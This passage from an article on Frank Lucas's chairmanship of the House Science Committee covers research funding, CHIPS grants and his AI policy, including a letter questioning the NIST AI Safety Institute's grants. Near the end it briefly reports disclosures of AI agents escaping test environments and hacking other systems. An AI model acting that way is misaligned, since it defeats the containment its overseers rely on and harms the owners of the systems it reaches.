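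The bill faced no organized opposition but never got a vote in the full House. In March 2024, Lucas was still waiting for Congress to finish that year's overdue appropriations. He told Nextgov/FCW that authorizations like this one would "create the platform from which we can persuade the appropriators" (*House Science chairman looks to pass quantum bill*). A bipartisan group of senators introduced a new renewal bill in January 2026. That June, Trump signed two executive orders, one of them to speed up quantum research (Kelley, 2026, *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*), but while an order can direct agencies, it cannot replace an expired authorization.

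The NASA bill got further. It set policy and spending levels for the agency and backed Artemis, the already delayed program to return astronauts to the Moon. The House passed it 366 to 36 in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. This was less serious for NASA because the CHIPS and Science Act had included a NASA authorization two years earlier. A successor bill cleared the House committee 37 to 0 in February 2026, according to LegiList's *Atmospheric science and weather*.

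Lucas called drones his third priority. He wanted a coordinated federal research program on drones and "advanced air mobility," which includes small electric aircraft that could carry passengers or cargo. The research would have promoted civilian uses such as farming and predicting wildfires. His bill did not pass on its own, but in May 2024 Congress included part of the idea, a section on drone and air mobility research, in the law that reauthorized the Federal Aviation Administration.

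### The research money

Lucas said in 2022 that he could better protect the CHIPS and Science Act's research money as chair. NSF is the best test of this because the law's largest planned increases were for that agency. NSF's planned five-year total was $81 billion. Roll Call reported it as $102 billion, but that figure also covers NIST and the Commerce Department's regional programs.

| NSF, in millions of dollars | Authorized | Appropriated | Gap |
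|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fiscal year 2023 | 11,897 | 9,874 | 2,023 |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 15,647 | 9,060 | 6,587 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 16,707 | 9,060 | 7,647 |
| Total | 44,251 | 27,994 | 16,257 |

Congress provided 63% of the authorized amount over the three years. It settled the 2023 budget in December 2022, just before Lucas became chair. NSF's funding fell by 8% in the first budget of his chairmanship. In March 2025, two months after he left the chair, Congress kept the funding at the same level for the rest of the fiscal year.

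Most of this was outside his control. The deal that raised the federal debt limit in June 2023 capped annual spending for the next two years. The Biden administration's 2024 request for NSF was also 28% below the authorized level, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The bold vision of the CHIPS and Science Act* (2023). Lucas said only that he did not "necessarily agree" with every part of the 2024 appropriations. NSF might have lost more without him, but it ended up with less funding than it had when he became chair.

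In 2023, NSF's core research programs, the part of the agency Lucas cared about most, received 8% less than the law had authorized, while the new technology directorate received about 41% less.

The law also directed NSF to spread its research money more widely, by raising the share of grants going to states that have historically received little, including Oklahoma, from 12.6% in 2021 to 20% by 2029. Lucas argued that talented people in much of the country never learned what scientific careers were open to them. The target does not depend on a bigger budget, but without one, other states would have to get less. A separate program for regional technology hubs received $500 million in 2023, a quarter of that year's authorized amount, so the Commerce Department planned five to ten smaller grants instead of 20 large ones.

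NSF's budget is unlikely to reach the 2022 law's funding levels soon. The Senate's draft for fiscal year 2027 rejects Trump's proposed cuts and holds the agency's budget flat or raises it slightly. That would still be less than half of what the law authorizes for the year.

### Conditions on the chip grants

The semiconductor program did not have this problem, because the law itself funded it. Lucas was concerned about how the Commerce Department was spending the money. The committee held its first hearing on the program in September 2023, while he was recovering from an accident with a bull on his ranch. Brian Babin of Texas presided, and Lucas sent a written statement, printed in the House Science Committee's *CHIPS on the Table* (2024).

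He objected that the department wanted chipmakers to provide childcare and was encouraging them to use unionized workers. He called these "extraneous provisions" that served a social agenda and added time and cost to building factories, leaving less money for making chips. He also warned that Congress would be less willing to make another large investment in technology if this one disappointed. Babin added that the department was judging applicants partly on whether they would forgo share buybacks, although the law barred only buybacks funded by the grants.

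Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied that childcare was "a business issue," because companies could not hire enough workers unless women could take the jobs. She said the industry already needed 100,000 technicians and would soon need about 300,000. She also said that companies that bought back shares could still get grants, but that the department wanted applicants to invest in research and American factories.

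Lucas was right that Congress had not written a childcare requirement into the law. It is less clear whether the conditions did any harm. Neither he nor Babin estimated their cost, and by January 2025 the department had signed final awards for most of the $39 billion set aside for manufacturing. Not all Republicans were hostile. Mike Garcia of California, who had voted for the law, told Raimondo that companies in his district were very positive about her staff.

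At the hearing, Babin got Raimondo to promise that the department would release no money until it had finished its rules to stop recipients from expanding advanced chip production in China. The department issued the rules three days later, though she had said they were only weeks away anyway.

### Leaving the chair

After four years as ranking member and two as chair, Lucas had again reached his party's six-year limit. He ran to succeed the retiring Patrick McHenry of North Carolina as chair of the Financial Services Committee, where Lucas was the most senior of the remaining Republicans. Andy Barr of Kentucky, French Hill of Arkansas and Bill Huizenga of Michigan also ran. In December 2024 the party's steering committee chose Hill.

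Babin took over the Science Committee in January 2025. His district includes NASA's Johnson Space Center, and he had long been the senior Republican on the space subcommittee. When the committee took up the weather bill again that September, he called the version the House had passed under Lucas a "proven framework."

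## His position on AI, NIST and the AI Safety Institute

Lucas thinks the federal government should pay for AI research and help write voluntary standards, but he is wary of binding rules. At a hearing in June 2023, he said Congress should "establish proper safeguards without overregulation" (transcript, House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He also said the country "cannot and should not try to copy China's playbook," by which he meant state investment funds, officially designated "national AI champions" and tax breaks for startups. He expected NIST to do much of the practical work. NIST has no power to regulate, and he likes to call it "industry's laboratory."

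### The 2020 law and the risk framework

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 set up a national strategy for AI research, education and standards. Johnson sponsored the bill, and Lucas was its leading Republican backer. U.S. Congress' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), the official record, shows that Johnson introduced it on March 12, 2020, with Lucas first among five cosponsors. House Science Committee's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Enacted* (2020), a press release from the committee's Republicans, credits both with introducing it and names Lucas first.

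That version called for nearly $6.5 billion over five years (McLaughlin, 2020, *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership*). Congress added the legislation to the annual defense bill, which became law on January 1, 2021, over a veto by President Trump that was unrelated to AI. Lucas said that America's lead in AI was narrowing and that the country should also lead in "setting the rules of the road." He used the same phrase two years later about voluntary guidance.

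That guidance was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the law had required and NIST published on January 26, 2023. It describes how an organization can assign responsibility for the risks of its AI systems, identify where each system will operate and whom it could harm, measure those risks, and act on them. NIST does not check whether organizations follow it. In the House Science Committee's *Lucas Congratulates NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), Lucas praised the agency's "transparent, bottom-up approach" and argued that input from government, universities and industry had made the guidance useful to the people who would apply it.

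The framework's obvious weakness is that a careless company can ignore it. The AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations wrote to congressional appropriators that the framework was widely adopted, but they gave no figures.

In January 2023, Lucas told Roll Call that if the semiconductor program succeeded, he could see "the same kind of big investments" in AI or quantum computing, though perhaps not soon. This is in tension with his warning about China's playbook. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, the Commerce Department chose which companies to subsidize, which is also industrial policy. The "strategic investments" Lucas wanted differed from China's approach only in degree.

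### The June 2023 hearing

At the June hearing, Lucas cited a Stanford ranking in which nine of the ten universities publishing the most AI papers were Chinese, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in tenth place. The number of papers is a poor guide to who builds the best systems, and Lucas accepted that the most sophisticated research was still American. But he thought China was closing the gap in quality, because other researchers were citing Chinese papers almost as often as American ones.

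Lucas asked Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, to compare regulating particular uses of AI with broadly restricting its development or deployment. Lucas said agencies could already set rules for particular uses, and that the Department of Transportation, for example, could set benchmarks that self-driving cars must meet before they use public roads. Matheny replied that for the most worrying systems, large general-purpose models, "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript House Hearing on AI Advancing Innovation in the National Interest*. Matheny suggested that federal contracts with suppliers of computing power could require developers to test models, including by red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a system misbehave.

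Clément Delangue's view was closer to Lucas's. Delangue heads Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, and he compared AI to software, which governments regulate in particular applications rather than in general.

Matheny had identified the weakness in Lucas's approach. Transportation officials know how cars are used, but no agency has authority over everything a chatbot might help someone do. Testing models before release is one way to fill that gap, and it became one of the AI Safety Institute's main jobs.

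Other witnesses questioned whether oversight and competition were at odds. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher then at Harvard, said that "brakes help you drive faster." Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said fear of China should not deter oversight of the industry. Lofgren thought regulation might be necessary but worried that Congress knew too little to design a licensing system, and was more interested in having developers register. Her position was fairly close to Lucas's. The Washington Times (2023) contrasted Lucas's caution with the plans of other Democrats, particularly Schumer, who was already pressing the Senate to write a regulatory framework.

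### The letter of December 14, 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 gave NIST many new tasks. Two days later the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST that would write guidance on advanced AI models, test them and pay for outside research.

Lucas and Lofgren wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, six weeks after that. The Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees also signed: Mike Collins of Georgia, Haley Stevens of Michigan, Jay Obernolte of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. They praised NIST's work on trustworthy AI but criticized the field where it would have to find research partners. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not been revised in response to expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. *Science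 Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Foushee's office, quotes their warning that good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop. They said the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right."

In the letter, the members complained that some outside groups "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims." As an example of work that had skipped academic peer review, a footnote cited a RAND report on whether advanced AI could help someone carry out a biological attack. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* adds that the members did not want NIST to pay for research that used invalid tests or failed to reduce risks. They asked for a staff briefing on how NIST would award grants, and expected NIST to hold recipients to the same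 scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

Lucas's spokeswoman, Heather Vaughan, said NIST told committee staff on November 2 that it intended to fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public listening session on November 17 or in a briefing for congressional staff on December 11. Vaughan would not name the groups, but two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, said one was RAND, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

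RAND was a sensitive choice. Its senior staff had contributed heavily to Biden's order. That year RAND had also received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruism. The movement gives unusual weight to the risk of an AI catastrophe, and critics thought such funding drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

NIST responded that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made." It would not say what it had told the staff on November 2. Its statement does not contradict Vaughan's account, since an agency can intend to fund a group before it formally decides to. The members had a strong case on this point. If RAND was one of the two groups, NIST was considering a noncompetitive grant to an organization that had helped shape the order behind the work.

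The scientific criticism was less even-handed. A lack of peer review does not distinguish safety research from other AI research, much of which also circulates before review. But the example was well chosen, because relying on the earlier RAND report as evidence of a danger would have been premature. In January 2024 RAND published fuller results from its biological-attack experiment and found no significant difference between the plans of teams that had used a language model and those of teams that had only the internet.

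### Too much work for NIST

At a hearing with Locascio on May 22, 2024, Lucas repeated almost word for word the letter's warning about rushing. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2024), he said he was pleased that the administration valued NIST's expertise. But NIST was a small agency with resources "spread exceptionally thin," he said, and he feared that the tasks in Biden's order would take attention from its core programs. Locascio told him that NIST was "on target to meet all" of the order's deadlines, according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024).

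Other programs were struggling. NIST had fallen behind on the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of software security flaws that companies use to protect their systems. It also dropped the last $3.8 million it had planned for a university center on forensic evidence. In written answers after the hearing, NIST (2024) attributed the forensic decision solely to its budget, which Congress had cut, leaving $33 million less for research. NIST had tried to protect the emerging technologies that Congress had named as priorities, which gives Lucas's worry some support, but the main cause of the shortage was Congress's cut.

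NIST was spending only $6 million on the AI Safety Institute, and Locascio said it would be "very, very tough" to keep evaluating models and writing guidance without more money. According to the *USAISI Funding Letter* from Sen. Young's office, a group of senators had requested $10 million to start the institute and expected the money to pay for staff, test environments and joint research. For fiscal year 2025, the administration wanted $50 million for NIST's AI work, including $40.1 million for the institute. Lucas asked in writing why it needed so much. NIST answered that it planned to turn a pilot project into a reliable system for testing the most advanced models before companies released them.

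He also asked why the institute had not published its statement of goals sooner. NIST replied that the director had started only in February and had needed about three months to hire staff and consult people. Lucas was entitled to ask, but the question fits poorly with his advice not to hurry.

Members of both parties had doubts at the hearing. Foushee thought the institute's scope was unclear and feared it would focus on existential threats instead of "concrete tangible harms." Locascio promised its work would be based on science.

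### The case for making the institute permanent

In July 2024 nearly 50 companies and groups, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked Lucas and the other leaders of the House and Senate science committees to authorize the institute by law. Their arguments resembled his own. They said that NIST could not regulate them and that its standards would be voluntary. They also argued that many businesses were putting off using AI because they could not judge the risks, that most could not afford to design their own tests, and that other countries would develop standards if the United States did not.

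The request was urgent because a new president could close the institute, which existed only through executive action. That August, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to study their models' capabilities and risks and ways to reduce those risks, NIST announced. Supporters feared losing access to the models just as it became useful. More than 60 universities, companies and nonprofits later urged Congress to act before its session ended, according to Public Knowledge's *Letter in Support of AI Safety Institute Authorization*.

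Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported that Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order and that Cruz, the incoming chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was a vocal critic of it. But Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, thought the institute might be one of the more efficient ways to give the whole government technical help with AI.

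In September 2024, Lucas's committee approved H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have made the institute permanent and renamed it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The Senate Commerce Committee had already approved a similar bill at the end of July. Obernolte sponsored the House bill and Lucas, as chair, scheduled the vote, less than a year after both had been among the six signers of the December letter.

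Later in September the committee approved a bill that would have had NIST add security flaws in AI systems to the National Vulnerability Database and study whether organizations should voluntarily report AI incidents. Using an existing database was sensible, but NIST was already behind on it, and the bill would have added more work. Other AI bills on the committee's 2024 list, *Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with education and small businesses, and Lucas and Lofgren introduced one together on the AI workforce.

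None of them became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) concluded that members had made "lofty promises" on AI but had not passed any large package.

### How the letter's doubts have held up

AI systems have become far more capable since the letter, and researchers are still working out how to test them. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its cosigners asked Congress to give NIST more money to find ways to measure AI systems' capabilities and risks. They said effective federal oversight requires sound test methods.

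The groups' request for a bigger NIST budget supports the members' warning that good tests could take years. Groups seeking that money have a reason to stress how much work remains, but several of them work on AI safety themselves. Their request is not evidence for or against the letter's other charges, that the field was secretive and self-referential.

The members said less about what the government should do in the meantime, while companies kept releasing stronger models. Reuters reported in December 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. Immature tests are a reason both to distrust reassuring results and to pay for better tests. The members did not ask NIST to stop work, and an open competition for grants need not have delayed the institute much, so lack of money was probably the larger obstacle.

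### From AISI to CAISI

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and by February the institute's staff expected firings. At a Science Committee hearing that month, Obernolte promised to try again to establish the institute in law (Baksh, 2025). In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). The committee's 2024 bill would also have removed "safety" from the name. The center continued testing, and the administration planned to use it for security analyses of leading models (Government Executive, 2026).

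CAISI's funding has hardly grown. According to the April 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Congress's last appropriation gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI. That $10 million is a quarter of what NIST had sought for the institute two years earlier. *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the administration had proposed cutting NIST's overall budget by 28%, but Congress kept it roughly level.

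CAISI still had no authorizing law in January 2026, when Obernolte said his planned Great American AI Act would provide one. In July, House members from both parties introduced a separate bill drawn from that proposal, which includes audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Such oversight would go well beyond the voluntary guidance Lucas championed as chair.

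Lucas has said little in public about AI since he gave up the Science Committee. Babin now issues the committee's statements on AI, including one in September 2026 after a briefing on a cyber incident involving an AI agent, according to the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Lucas press releases that Capitol Releases lists for early 2026 are mostly about the farm bill, banking and the Federal Reserve, which match his current committee work.

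On May 22, 2025, Lucas cast one important vote on AI when he supported the Republican tax and spending bill, which passed the House 215 to 214. It included a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. All but five House Republicans voted for the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause, and Congress dropped a similar proposal from the defense bill that December after members of both parties objected. Lucas's vote is weak evidence of what he thought about the pause, because he could not vote for the tax cuts without also voting for it. The pause would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so it fits his warnings about overregulation better than his call for safeguards.
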